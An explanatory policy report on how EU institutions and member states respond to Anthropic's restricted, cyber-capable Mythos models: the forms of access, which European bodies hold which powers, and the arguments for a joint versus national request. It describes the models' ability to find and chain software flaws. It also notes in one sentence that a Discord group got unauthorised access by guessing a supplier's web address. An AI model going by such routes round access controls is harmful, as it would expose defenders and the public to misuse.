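# How EU member states coordinate on the cyber risks of frontier AI and on access for their firms

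## Restricted AI models and who decides in Europe

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available or in development at a given time. By 2026 the best of these models were so good at finding security flaws in software that their developers began to limit who could use some of them. A restricted model is a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, that its developer supplies only to approved organisations because of its cyber capabilities. Developers restrict access because a model that helps defenders find and repair flaws can also help attackers find and exploit them.

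In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave a restricted AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small and mostly American group of organisations. EU governments had no agreed way to respond. They could ask for access as one bloc, leave each country to make its own arrangements, strengthen their defences without waiting, or try to depend less on American developers. Each option has supporters. The choice is harder because different European bodies have power over cybersecurity, banks and AI developers. Some act for all 27 EU states and others only for those that use the euro.

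### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In its launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company claimed that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over a few weeks, its staff had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that remain unpatched because those who could fix them don't know about them. Every major operating system and web browser had some. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash a machine remotely. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers,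 to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

Anthropic's own engineers produced this evidence, and in April outsiders could check little of it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) withheld details of the flaws because over 99% still had no patch. For some, they published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints with which they could later prove what they had known. Outside contractors manually reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. The figure of thousands of serious flaws is an extrapolation from that sample. Old flaws are also not necessarily dangerous. Carlini and colleagues thought the one in FFmpeg would be hard to turn into a working attack.

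In its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic attributed its decision to withhold the model largely to the model's cyber skills, which serve attack as well as defence. It added in a footnote that the decision was not required by its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, perhaps without the same care, and wanted the owners of important software to find and repair its flaws first. It hoped eventually to release models of this class widely, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. The model's existence was already public because Fortune had disclosed it in March, after Anthropic mistakenly left a draft blog post open to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft,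 access*).

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic named eleven partners, all headquartered in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. They could use the model to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work.

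JPMorganChase was the only bank on the list, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software but did not publish their names, so the list alone is not proof that every European bank was left out. It is likely, though, because European companies had received no access by early May, according to The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026). Officials complained that they were judging the risk from rumours, the same article reported.

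The group grew in June, when Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Within days, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and a successor to Mythos Preview, Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*). Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are separate restricted models, so an organisation that had access to one may not have had access to the other.

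### What a bank gets from "access"

European officials and newspapers have used the word "access" for four different things. A large bank in Madrid, for example, might run its payments on Linux servers, programs from a dozen suppliers and code its own staff wrote.

A bank that is briefed on the model learns what sort of flaws it finds, how fast it works and when the developer might release it. The board can use this to raise the security budget or demand faster patching, but the bank does not learn of any flaws in its own systems. In early May the European Commission, the EU's executive, had roughly this level of information. Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner for the economy, said that Anthropic had briefed the Commission on the model's "cyber capabilities and risks", according to The Star's *EU in talks with Anthropic to get banks tested for Mythos flaws* (2026). European politicians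 could therefore truthfully say in the same week that they had no access, which they complained about, and that they were in contact with the company.

Findings are the flaws a model discovers, or the patches that fix them. If a member of Project Glasswing discovers a weakness in the Linux kernel and the maintainers repair it, the Madrid bank can install the update without any contact with Anthropic. But the bank does not choose which code is searched. Nobody else has the code its own staff wrote, so flaws there stay hidden unless the bank lets an organisation with the model examine it. The Commission's talks in May were about this kind of help. It wanted European companies and banks to have their systems tested for the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview could uncover.

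Evaluation access lets a public body test a model to judge what it can do. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* how the model performed in hacking exercises and simulated multi-step attacks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 by September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The Madrid bank may get better guidance from authorities that have seen the model at work, but nobody has examined the bank's systems. A headline such as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) is easy to misread, because that access did not let the bank's security team do anything new.

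With operational access, the bank's staff run the model on the bank's own systems, including in-house code, as JPMorganChase could from April. The terms changed on 6 October, when Anthropic opened a larger scheme with three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The Madrid bank could apply for Defense Access to investigate incidents and check whether a reported flaw is real, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. It would have to show that it has a proper testing team to get Red Team Access, which lets up to 75 people attack the bank's own systems with permission. Specialized Access covers high-risk tests of critical systems, and Anthropic's examples include the infrastructure for transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews every application for that tier with the US government.

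Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw even this fullest form of access when it sees activity that breaks its policies, and in most cases it keeps data on what enrolled customers do with the model. The US government can also intervene, as it did on 12 June when it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

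### Who holds which power

The developer of a restricted model decides whether a bank gets access to it, within the limits of American law, and no European body can grant that access. European authorities can ask for the model, warn about it and supervise the organisations that might use it or be harmed by it. One of them, the Commission, also supervises the developer.

National governments have the widest freedom. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Member states therefore control their own intelligence services and military networks, as well as much of the contact between European cyber agencies and their American counterparts. Every state has a cybersecurity authority, such as the BSI in Germany or ANSSI in France, which advises companies and helps them after an attack. The treaty does not prevent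 such an agency from approaching a developer on its own. The EU still regulates the security of banks, power companies and hospitals, because they trade in the single market. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held in *La Quadrature du Net* that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

The Eurogroup, the informal meeting of euro-area finance ministers, coordinates policy but passes no binding acts. Swissinfo's *El Eurogrupo vigilará el impacto de nuevos modelos de IA como Mythos* reports that on 4 May the ministers agreed to hold a series of discussions on models such as Mythos Preview, after hearing Claudia Buch, who leads banking supervision at the European Central Bank (ECB). The ministers can agree on a common message to Anthropic or to Washington, but if they want a law, the Commission has to propose it, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU,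 where all 27 governments sit, have to adopt it. The ministers' focus has also shifted. The summary of their 9 November meeting in the Council of the EU's *Eurogroup* (2026) covers the digital euro, the ECB presidency and defence financing, but has no item on AI.

ECB Banking Supervision has much stronger powers, but over far fewer organisations. It directly supervises the significant banks, roughly 110 groups that hold over four fifths of the euro area's banking assets, while national authorities supervise the smaller ones. It can demand information, send inspectors, order a bank to fix weaknesses and impose penalties. In the spring its staff used the mildest of these powers, holding calls with the banks' chief risk officers and collecting information on how the banks were preparing for AI-assisted attacks, according to The Next Web. The ECB cannot give orders to Anthropic or to the electricity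 company that the Madrid bank depends on.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. Its board raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026) from Malta's financial supervisor, the MFSA. It then issued the *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026). Unlike an ESRB recommendation, a warning does not require the authorities that receive it to act or explain why they have not. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets then jointly urged financial firms and their supervisors to act quickly, as Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026) reported.

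ENISA advises and supports the national cyber agencies and has no power to instruct a bank or a developer. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, gives it a new task. Together with the Commission's research centre, ENISA is to build a secure platform where public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure can try out AI for cyber defence. Participants must bring their own keys to the models and pay their own costs, so the platform will mainly help organisations that already have access to a restricted model.

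The Commission proposes EU laws and, through its AI Office, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The AI Office is also buying in expertise through a consortium it has set up under the French consultancy Capgemini to model cyber risks and test advanced systems, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The Commission has chosen to persuade developers to give companies access. It planned a Blueprint for the last quarter of 2026, a guidance document with criteria developers could use to select European organisations. The Commission stated in the Action Plan that the Blueprint would place no new obligations on developers.

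### What DORA and NIS2 require

Two EU laws define what the Madrid bank and its suppliers must do, whether or not they have access to a restricted model. DORA, the EU's cyber-resilience regulation for finance, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage the risks of their computer systems, report major incidents, test their defences and control the risks from outside technology suppliers. Firms that the authorities select must also have specialists simulate real attacks on their live systems at least every three years.

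NIS2, the cybersecurity directive for critical sectors, requires medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health, food and waste, to take security measures in proportion to their risks. These measures include handling vulnerabilities and checking suppliers. After a significant incident, organisations must send the national authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

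For the Madrid bank, DORA takes precedence where the two laws overlap. Neither law grants a right to use a particular AI model, and the bank's duty to manage its risks is the same whether or not it can get access to one.

### Why "euro area" and "EU" differ

Twenty-one of the 27 EU states use the euro, the latest being Bulgaria, which adopted it on 1 January 2026. Czechia, Denmark, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Sweden do not. Their place in the bodies and laws described above varies a good deal:

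| Body or law | The 21 euro states | The six other states |
|---|---|---|
| Eurogroup, regular format | Members | No seat |
| Eurogroup, inclusive format | Members | Their ministers take part |
| ECB Banking Supervision | Covers their banks | Only if a state opts in; none of the six had done so when Bulgaria joined the euro |
| ESRB | Central bank governor votes | Central bank governor votes |
| ENISA | Seat on the management board | Seat on the management board |
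| AI Act, DORA and NIS2 | In force | In force |

The Eurogroup meets in two formats that are often confused. On 9 July, ministers discussed the euro area's budgets in the regular format and AI and cybersecurity in the inclusive one, where the head of the French AI developer Mistral joined them, according to the Council of the EU's *Eurogroup, 9 July 2026* (2026). The inclusive format takes in all 27 EU states, according to Agence Europe's *Euro area ministers review development of digital finance*. Polish and Swedish ministers may therefore take part in a "Eurogroup" debate on AI, but a letter from the ECB to the significant banks does not go to a Polish bank.

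Some banking groups have supervisors both inside and outside the euro area. The ECB supervises the Baltic subsidiaries of the Swedish banks SEB and Swedbank, while the Swedish supervisor oversees their parent companies in Stockholm. If the euro area alone asked for access, and only for its banks, it would leave out six EU countries whose banks run much of the same software under the same EU laws, as well as the power companies and hospitals of all 27 member states.

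### Main events, April to December 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- 4 May: Euro-area finance ministers discuss Mythos Preview in Brussels and agree to return to the subject.
- 2 June: Anthropic adds about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing; NATO and ENISA have access too, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).
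- 9 June: Glasswing partners move from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, by the account of Tech Jacks Solutions (2026).
- 12 June: Anthropic disables Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers after a US export-control directive.
- 7 July: The Commission presents its Action Plan, and the ESRB publishes its warning of 25 June, as noted in Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026).
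- 9 July: The Eurogroup discusses AI and cybersecurity in its inclusive format.
- 2 August: The Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose AI models begin.
- 25 August: Anthropic has widened defenders' access to Mythos 5, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).
- 10 September: News agencies report that ENISA is testing Mythos 5.
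- 6 October: Anthropic opens its three tiers of access for security professionals.
- October: Attackers use AI in a campaign against the Commission, as mentioned in Bangla Mirror News' *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026).
- 1 December: EU ministers in Brussels call for a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.
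- 3 December: The Commission and Germany's BSI join American calls for stronger encryption.

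## The case for one European request for access

Carlos Cuerpo, Spain's economy minister and first deputy prime minister, made the clearest call for a joint approach to Anthropic. Arriving at the Eurogroup on 4 May, he said that the EU as a whole should seek early access to new AI models such as Mythos Preview, Swissinfo reported. He argued that Europe could not be a second-class region that has to wait for the models and for the chance to defend itself. A deal for Mythos Preview alone would have been out of date in five weeks, when Anthropic's partners moved to Mythos 5. Early access to each new model would need a lasting arrangement with the developers.

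Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, had made a similar case in April. In a Reuters interview carried in StratNews Global's *EU Should Seek Access To Anthropic's Mythos*, he called for the Commission and European governments to make an "official request" to Anthropic, "or rather the United States". The banks he had met knew about the threat but could not test which of their weaknesses Mythos would find. Joachim Nagel, the Bundesbank's president, wanted all relevant institutions to have access to avoid distorting competition.

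These officials agreed more on the need to ask than on what to ask for. Cuerpo wanted companies to have operational access to the models. Theurer wanted the same for banks, but he also spoke of Europe benefiting from the "insights", which might only require sharing findings. He wanted governments to approach Anthropic alongside the Commission, which could mean a joint letter signed by all 27 member states or a separate letter from each with the same request.

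### Shared software and payment links

Banks across the EU run many of the same programs, so an attacker who finds one flaw can often use it in several countries. The damage also spreads through payments. If a large Italian bank goes offline in the middle of the day, banks in Austria and France don't receive the money it owes them and may have to borrow to make their own payments. The Star reported that Luis de Guindos, then the ECB's vice-president, told a European Parliament committee that Europe had to protect its payment systems before anyone could exploit the flaws that Mythos Preview might expose. Cuerpo thought that such models might find weaknesses in almost every institution, inside and outside finance.

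These links also give each government a reason to spend too little on security. Suppose a small country must pay €10 million to search and repair the systems of its main payment company. The work would save the country €6 million in expected losses and save its neighbours €8 million. The work is worth doing for Europe, but the country would lose money if it paid alone. A joint programme could share the cost.

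For shared software, Europe mostly needs the model's findings and organisations that install patches quickly, so not every country necessarily needs the model itself.

A joint request would help more with code that no American company has a reason to examine. For example, a European supplier might sell the same accounting program to 200 savings banks in four countries. No single government is responsible for all of those banks, and perhaps none of them is important enough to attract Anthropic's attention. The EU could put the supplier near the top of its list.

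Payment links extend beyond the euro area and the EU, so they are also a reason to cooperate with Britain and Switzerland. They support joint action in general more than action by the EU in particular. But EU members have the practical advantage of already sharing laws and institutions.

Each additional organisation with access to the model also adds a risk that somebody will steal or misuse it. The Star reported that Valdis Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, was trying to get European companies included but accepted that Anthropic had tight controls because of concern about misuse. The EU could reduce this risk by requesting access for a few suppliers and payment companies whose software many others use.

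### Bargaining with Anthropic and Washington

A small country has little to offer a company that is turning applicants away. The EU has a market of about 450 million people and enforces the AI Act, which Cuerpo wanted ministers to consider using to secure access. Anthropic might also find one negotiation easier than 27, each with its own security conditions and list of favoured companies.

Kyriakos Pierrakakis, the Greek finance minister who presides over the Eurogroup, came close to this argument on 4 May. He told reporters that Europe didn't have "the luxury" of failing to open channels of communication with the United States, and that taking part in such talks on equal terms depended partly on how strong you are. On 1 October he told the Athens Democracy Forum that no state was strong enough to manage AI alone, according to *Πιερρακάκης* (Παπαδόπουλος, 2026). But on both occasions he was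 talking about international rules for AI. He gave a reason for countries to work together but no plan for getting a particular model to European banks.

The EU's size helps it bargain only if it has something that Anthropic or Washington wants and can credibly withhold it. Anthropic was not asking to sell Mythos Preview to the European public, so the EU could not bargain by threatening to keep it off the market. The EU could make cooperation on other matters easier or harder, but getting a bank's code tested that way would be slow.

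The US government might also have stopped Anthropic from agreeing. The White House opposed plans to give the model to more organisations, according to earlier Bloomberg reporting that The Star repeated. So it matters that Theurer corrected himself and named the United States as the place to send the request. The American order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 for everyone, later showed that a deal with the company could not guarantee access. American officials would probably take a European delegation more seriously than the government of Slovenia or Malta. But they could also link access to disputes over trade or defence, a risk that a bank might avoid by applying to Anthropic itself.

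A common front would also be hard to maintain. Suppose Anthropic offers Dutch banks access in June, while joint talks might produce a deal for all 27 countries in September. To keep the group together, the Dutch government would have to ask its banks to go without access for three months. No EU rule would require it to, and a Dutch bank that suffered an attack in July would have good reason to be angry. The EU's negotiators would also need the governments to agree on who should benefit before making a request.

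Governments may not need to bargain. In April, while Theurer was still calling for an official request, Reuters' sources said that Anthropic planned to give European banks access soon. This is some evidence that Anthropic had its own reasons to serve them. But European companies still had no access in early May, so those reasons may not have been enough. It is unclear from this whether one request would have worked faster than several.

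### Fair competition between banks

Nagel's argument is about competition between companies that have the model and companies that don't. JPMorganChase, which had Mythos Preview from April, competes with European banks for large corporate clients. If it can find flaws in its own code sooner, it may suffer fewer breakdowns, spend less on manual testing and reassure clients more easily. Bloomberg reported that the ministers' worries in May included European companies falling behind their American peers.

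The same thing could happen inside the EU. If Anthropic gave access to a large French bank but to no bank in Slovenia, a company in Ljubljana would have a new reason to move its money to the French bank, even if its Slovenian bank had followed every rule. Theurer also saw a danger that companies without the technology could come to depend on help from the state. Governments with good contacts in Washington might then protect their own banks better than other governments could, which is the kind of national advantage that the EU's limits on state aid are meant to prevent.

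The size of any such advantage is unknown. The officials who worried about competition in the spring did not point to a bank that had lost clients because it lacked Mythos Preview. The advantage should be largest for code that banks wrote themselves. It also depends on staff, since a small bank that learns of 500 possible flaws and has three people to check and repair them may be little safer by the end of the year.

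One successful request would narrow the gap between European and American banks, but it could leave the gaps within Europe unchanged. If Anthropic offered the EU 30 places, somebody would have to choose who got them. There is a good safety argument for putting the largest banks first, because they hold the most deposits, but they also need the least help to compete. An equal share for each country would give Malta as many places as Germany. The Commission's planned Blueprint, which includes criteria for selecting European organisations, is meant to settle this question, although developers would be free to ignore it.

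The competition argument has weakened since 6 October, when Anthropic began accepting applications from security teams under its three-tier scheme. A bank's nationality should now matter less than the quality of its testing team, at least for the two lower tiers. Nagel's concern still applies to the highest tier, where the US government takes part in the reviews.

### What ministers agreed on 4 May

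Eurogroup finance ministers agreed to launch a series of discussions about frontier models, according to Swissinfo. The accounts of the meeting mention no joint letter to Anthropic, no list of companies and no deadline. People who knew what was said in the room told Bloomberg that ministers had pushed for European companies to see Mythos Preview. The Star therefore described the mood fairly when it wrote that ministers were "pressing Anthropic" to let local companies see the model, but such coverage could easily leave the impression that the Eurogroup had made a formal demand.

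Eurogroup ministers' conversation with the heads of the euro area's bank supervisor and of its authority for failing banks focused on cybersecurity and AI, according to the Luxembourg finance ministry's account in Chronicle.lu (2026). The agenda, given in *Eurogroup 04.05.2026* (Italy's Permanent Representation to the EU, 2026), had no separate item on AI. It placed the conversation in the regular format, so ministers from the six EU countries outside the euro were probably absent when the Eurogroup first discussed the danger, although their banks faced it too.

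The Commission had gone further than the ministers. Dombrovskis said after the meeting that the Commission was trying to get European companies into the tests under way. The EU therefore already had one negotiator, the Commission, but it was asking for findings rather than the operational access that Cuerpo wanted. ENISA later tested Mythos 5, but those tests did not meet the Commission's request on behalf of companies.

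### The Eurogroup from June to December

Ministers kept discussing AI, but their focus shifted from access to American models towards Europe's own technology. In June they discussed "technological sovereignty", Europe's ability to develop and control important technologies such as AI, cloud computing and chips, according to The Brussels Times' *Euro area leaders emphasise fiscal caution amid growing tech ambitions* (2026). Pierrakakis complained that Europe had plenty of talent but too few companies that grew large enough to compete worldwide.

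On 9 July all 27 finance ministers discussed AI and cybersecurity, with Mistral's Arthur Mensch as their guest. Including all 27 was an improvement on May for anyone who wanted an EU-wide request. Pierrakakis warned afterwards that AI could help attackers as well as strengthen banks' defences, and noted that the ESRB and the ECB's bank supervisors had both raised the risks of frontier models that week. He did not request access to any model in those remarks.

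The ministers adopted a statement on digital finance that day and approved a work programme for the next twelve months. Pierrakakis said the statement dealt with legal clarity, new digital financial products and preparation for the risks that come with them. *Remarks by Kyriakos Pierrakakis following the Eurogroup meeting of 9 July 2026* (Pierrakakis, 2026) lists the programme's four priorities as budget coordination, the savings and investment union (a plan to channel more of Europeans' savings into European companies), competitiveness and economic security, and a stronger euro. The Brussels Times reported that the programme included AI, but Pierrakakis described AI as part of a wider interest in technology and the economy, not as a priority of its own. Access to restricted models could fit under "economic security", but he did not say that it would.

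AI was still on the Eurogroup's list for the coming months in mid-September, when Pierrakakis met the German finance minister in Berlin (The Brussels Times, *Eurogroup sets goals amid economic hurdles of inflation, ageing and AI*, 2026). Ministers then seem to have put more urgent business ahead of it, such as the oil prices and defence spending they discussed on 9 November (The Brussels Times, *Eurozone faces fiscal tension over defence spending, energy prices*). They again heard from the two banking authorities with which they had discussed AI in May, so the subject may have come up, but they announced no decision on it.

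Ten days later, Pierrakakis wrote to António Costa, who chairs the Euro Summit, the meeting of the euro area's national leaders. In the letter, he mentioned the rapid development of AI and said that ministers would keep discussing it in the coming months, according to The Brussels Times (2026). *L'Eurogruppo presenta la sua agenda per il 2027* (Bonini, 2026) describes new technologies as one of the themes of the Eurogroup's agenda for 2027. At the summit on 26 November, Pierrakakis urged leaders to speed up the adoption of AI (Enikos.gr, *Κυριάκος Πιερρακάκης*), which is a different goal from defending European companies against it.

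Pierrakakis gave his fullest account of AI in a speech at London Business School, which the Eurogroup released on 1 December. The Brussels Times' *EU faces AI reckoning, Eurogroup president warns* reported that he compared AI to "the race to the moon" and to a "democratised nuclear arms race". He meant that abilities which once required a state's resources could spread to companies and perhaps to malicious individuals, and he explained that he was not equating AI's destructive power with that of nuclear weapons, according to Proto Thema's *Πιερρακάκης*. Ministers had worried about the same danger in May. His main proposals, though, were economic. Dnews' *Πιερρακάκης* reported that he wanted Europe to adopt AI faster and invest more of its savings, and finance ministries and central banks to include AI in their forecasts and financial stability assessments.

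He also warned that the financial system could become more fragile if many institutions relied on similar models. He was talking about how institutions make decisions, but the point may apply to defence too. If one European deal led every bank to search its code with the same Anthropic model, the banks would all be likely to miss the same flaws. A joint request could avoid this by also seeking access to other developers' models.

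By early December, the Eurogroup had decided to hold discussions, issued a statement on digital finance and approved a work programme, but it had not publicly asked Anthropic or the American government for access.

### Whether finance ministers should be the ones to ask

Finance ministers are an odd choice to lead such a request because they don't run the cyber agencies that would have to check whether a bank can keep the model safe, and the Eurogroup can't give those agencies orders. Its president sets its meeting agendas, drafts its work programme and represents it in international forums, according to the Council of the EU's *Kyriakos Pierrakakis*. He can therefore raise the subject with American officials, but he can't decide who gets the model or promise anything on behalf of Germany's BSI or France's ANSSI.

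Still, a request needs much less legal power than a law. Finance ministers have a large say in national budgets, including funding for cyber agencies, and must deal with the consequences if a major bank fails. A joint message from them would show Anthropic and Washington that European governments care about the matter, and would make it harder for one government to quietly undercut the others.

The finance ministers' limits would matter more if Anthropic agreed to the request. Somebody would have to choose which organisations get access, check their security, and decide who hears first about a serious flaw and how to warn other countries without alerting attackers. The Commission, ENISA and the national agencies are better suited to these tasks. Hospitals and power companies also have little reason to expect a finance minister to include them, even though Cuerpo warned that models like Mythos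 Preview threatened every sector.

The case for one request is therefore stronger if the Commission makes it, with cyber agencies involved from the start and finance ministers representing the banks' interests. Theurer proposed something close to this in April. The Commission was already talking to Anthropic when the ministers met in May, and they could have strengthened its negotiating position by saying publicly which kind of access Europe wanted, which organisations should have it first and what conditions Europe would accept in return.

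## The case for each country making its own arrangements

National authorities acted without waiting for the finance ministers to agree on a common approach. By 11 April, four days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, was in contact with the company. The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, said her staff had not been able to test the model but had learned something about how it worked from its developers, according to dpa's *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). The Eurogroup first discussed the model more than three weeks later. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access for the whole bloc.

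One government can therefore move faster than 27, although in this case moving early got the BSI a briefing but not access to the model. The other arguments for acting alone concern national security, secrecy and each agency's knowledge of its own country's companies. Officials have rarely turned these arguments into policy. Plattner, Theurer of the Bundesbank and Cuerpo of Spain all wanted a response to Mythos Preview, but none proposed that their country make its own deal without the rest of the EU.

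### What national agencies can do

If Anthropic told a government about an unpatched flaw in a program that controls water pumps, somebody would have to find out which waterworks run the program, reach the right engineers that night and persuade them to disconnect it. The national cybersecurity agency is most likely to have their telephone numbers. NIS2 makes each state keep a list of its essential and important organisations, but states need not give the Commission the names, only the number in each sector. France and Italy also keep secret lists of their most sensitive operators. In slides for GI Regionalgruppe Köln, the Cologne branch of Germany's computing society, the BSI lists internet providers, the car industry and the 40 companies in Germany's main share index among its contacts.

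Some defences also need police or intelligence powers that EU bodies don't have. In June, the German parliament was considering a bill to allow "active cyber defence", which would let the authorities intervene against an attack. Marina Link, vice-president of the Federal Criminal Police Office, complained that the police had to wait until the damage was done, according to dpa-AFX's *Cybergefahr wächst mit KI* (2026). The federal and state governments had opened a joint centre the week before to counter espionage, sabotage and cyberattacks.

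These measures clearly fall under national security, which the EU treaty leaves to each state. A government can also negotiate with Anthropic for its banks, but it can't claim that the banks' security is purely a national matter, because EU law already covers it.

### Keeping unpatched flaws secret

Anyone who learns about an unpatched flaw can exploit it, and each new recipient makes a leak more likely. If each government holding a list of flaws had a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, sharing the list among all 27 member states would raise the chance of a leak from 1% to about 24%.

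Members of a group on the chat service Discord had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview by guessing its web address in an outside supplier's systems, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*. A government that shares its secrets with nobody else may therefore still lose them through a supplier.

The calculation above also leaves out the harm secrecy can do. If attackers find the flaw themselves, the 26 governments that weren't told about it can't protect their companies. An agency can share flaws selectively, telling the supplier that has to write the patch and then only the countries where organisations use the program. A European arrangement could follow the same rule, so the risk of leaks is a stronger reason to limit who learns about each flaw than to make separate national deals.

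Governments also have reason to keep some flaws secret because they use them. German intelligence services and investigators exploit flaws to investigate terrorist networks and serious crimes, according to ZDFheute's *Claude Mythos von Anthropic*. About two weeks after the launch, inSüdthüringen's *Claude Mythos* reported that officials at several German authorities feared that only selected American agencies might in future have the flaws needed to read encrypted messages. A government with its own access could look for such flaws without telling its neighbours. Officials are unlikely to say this publicly, so it is hard to know how much it matters.

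The BSI's job is to get software flaws fixed. Plattner thought that tools like Mythos Preview could eventually leave software with no unknown flaws of the traditional kind, which would help hospitals but hurt investigators who rely on them. The BSI answers to the digital ministry and the interior ministry, according to dpa-AFX's *KI findet Schwachstellen*, and the interior ministry also oversees the federal police and domestic intelligence service. German ministers would therefore have to decide which findings to pass on and which to keep.

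A 2017 case shows the danger of governments keeping software flaws secret. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had been secretly using a flaw when hackers got hold of it and used it to build WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded money. WannaCry hit British hospitals and the display boards of Germany's railways. The harm fell largely on people outside the United States, who had no say in the decision to keep the flaw secret.

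### Germany acts at home but wants a European answer

POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cyber agencies in Europe, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic about Mythos, according to The Decoder. The other agencies may also have had contact with Anthropic but preferred not to discuss it.

German banks and authorities began a joint review within ten days of the launch. In Reuters' *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026), Kolja Gabriel of the German Banking Association said the association was consulting its member banks' cyber experts, the finance ministry and other authorities. Reuters reported that the Bundesbank was also involved. Gabriel expected a series of software updates as companies with the model fixed the flaws it found.

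The association also set up a working group to advise smaller banks in particular. The association's head, Christian Sewing, said the model was no cause for panic but belonged in daily risk management, though he also runs Deutsche Bank and so has reason to sound calm (Bloomberg's *German Banks Aren’t Panicking Over Mythos AI Threat, Sewing Says* (2026)). But on 12 May BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, called the cyber risks "growing" and "substantial" and announced a new division for targeted inspections of financial firms, according to Reuters' *Germany's finance watchdog to make targeted inspections amid 'substantial' AI risks* (2026). BaFin's president, Mark Branson, expected the new models to exploit the flaws they found "ever more rapidly", Reuters reported.

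A supervisor doesn't need a restricted model to check how quickly a bank installs updates, but it may need more expertise to judge the bank's own use of AI. StratNews Global mentions a survey in which financial authorities lagged well behind the firms they supervise in adopting AI.

BaFin and the national cyber agency gave banks more detailed advice at a webinar on 24 June. BaFin's view was that full compliance with DORA and good basic security were a sound start but not enough, according to a factsheet from the banking association, Bankenverband (2026). Banks had to be ready to assess and close many new flaws in a short time, beginning with critical systems, and to find some other protection for old systems that nobody can patch. The factsheet also advises banks to:

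- automate at least part of their patching and their response to incidents;
- demand better security from suppliers;
- specify the exact version of any open-source component they use, and not automatically take the latest one, because attackers increasingly tamper with such components;
- use AI to search the code they write themselves.

The factsheet suggests that a smaller bank appoint one person to follow up each flaw until it is closed. Only the advice on searching in-house code clearly calls for an AI model, and the factsheet does not specify a restricted one. The BSI had issued its own security advisory two days earlier. The advisory warned that AI makes attacks faster, easier and accessible to less skilled people, according to the Dresden Institute for Data Protection's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Cybersecurity*.

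The BSI's annual report, published on 19 November, shows how little time companies have to fix known flaws. In the previous reporting period, attackers took an average of 53 days to exploit a flaw after it became known. The average fell to 25 days in the latest period and to eight in the second quarter of 2026, according to Presse Augsburg's *BSI-Bericht*. Newly disclosed flaws rose by 35% to 160 a day. The figures cover all attackers, so they don't show how much of the change was due to AI, let alone to Mythos Preview.

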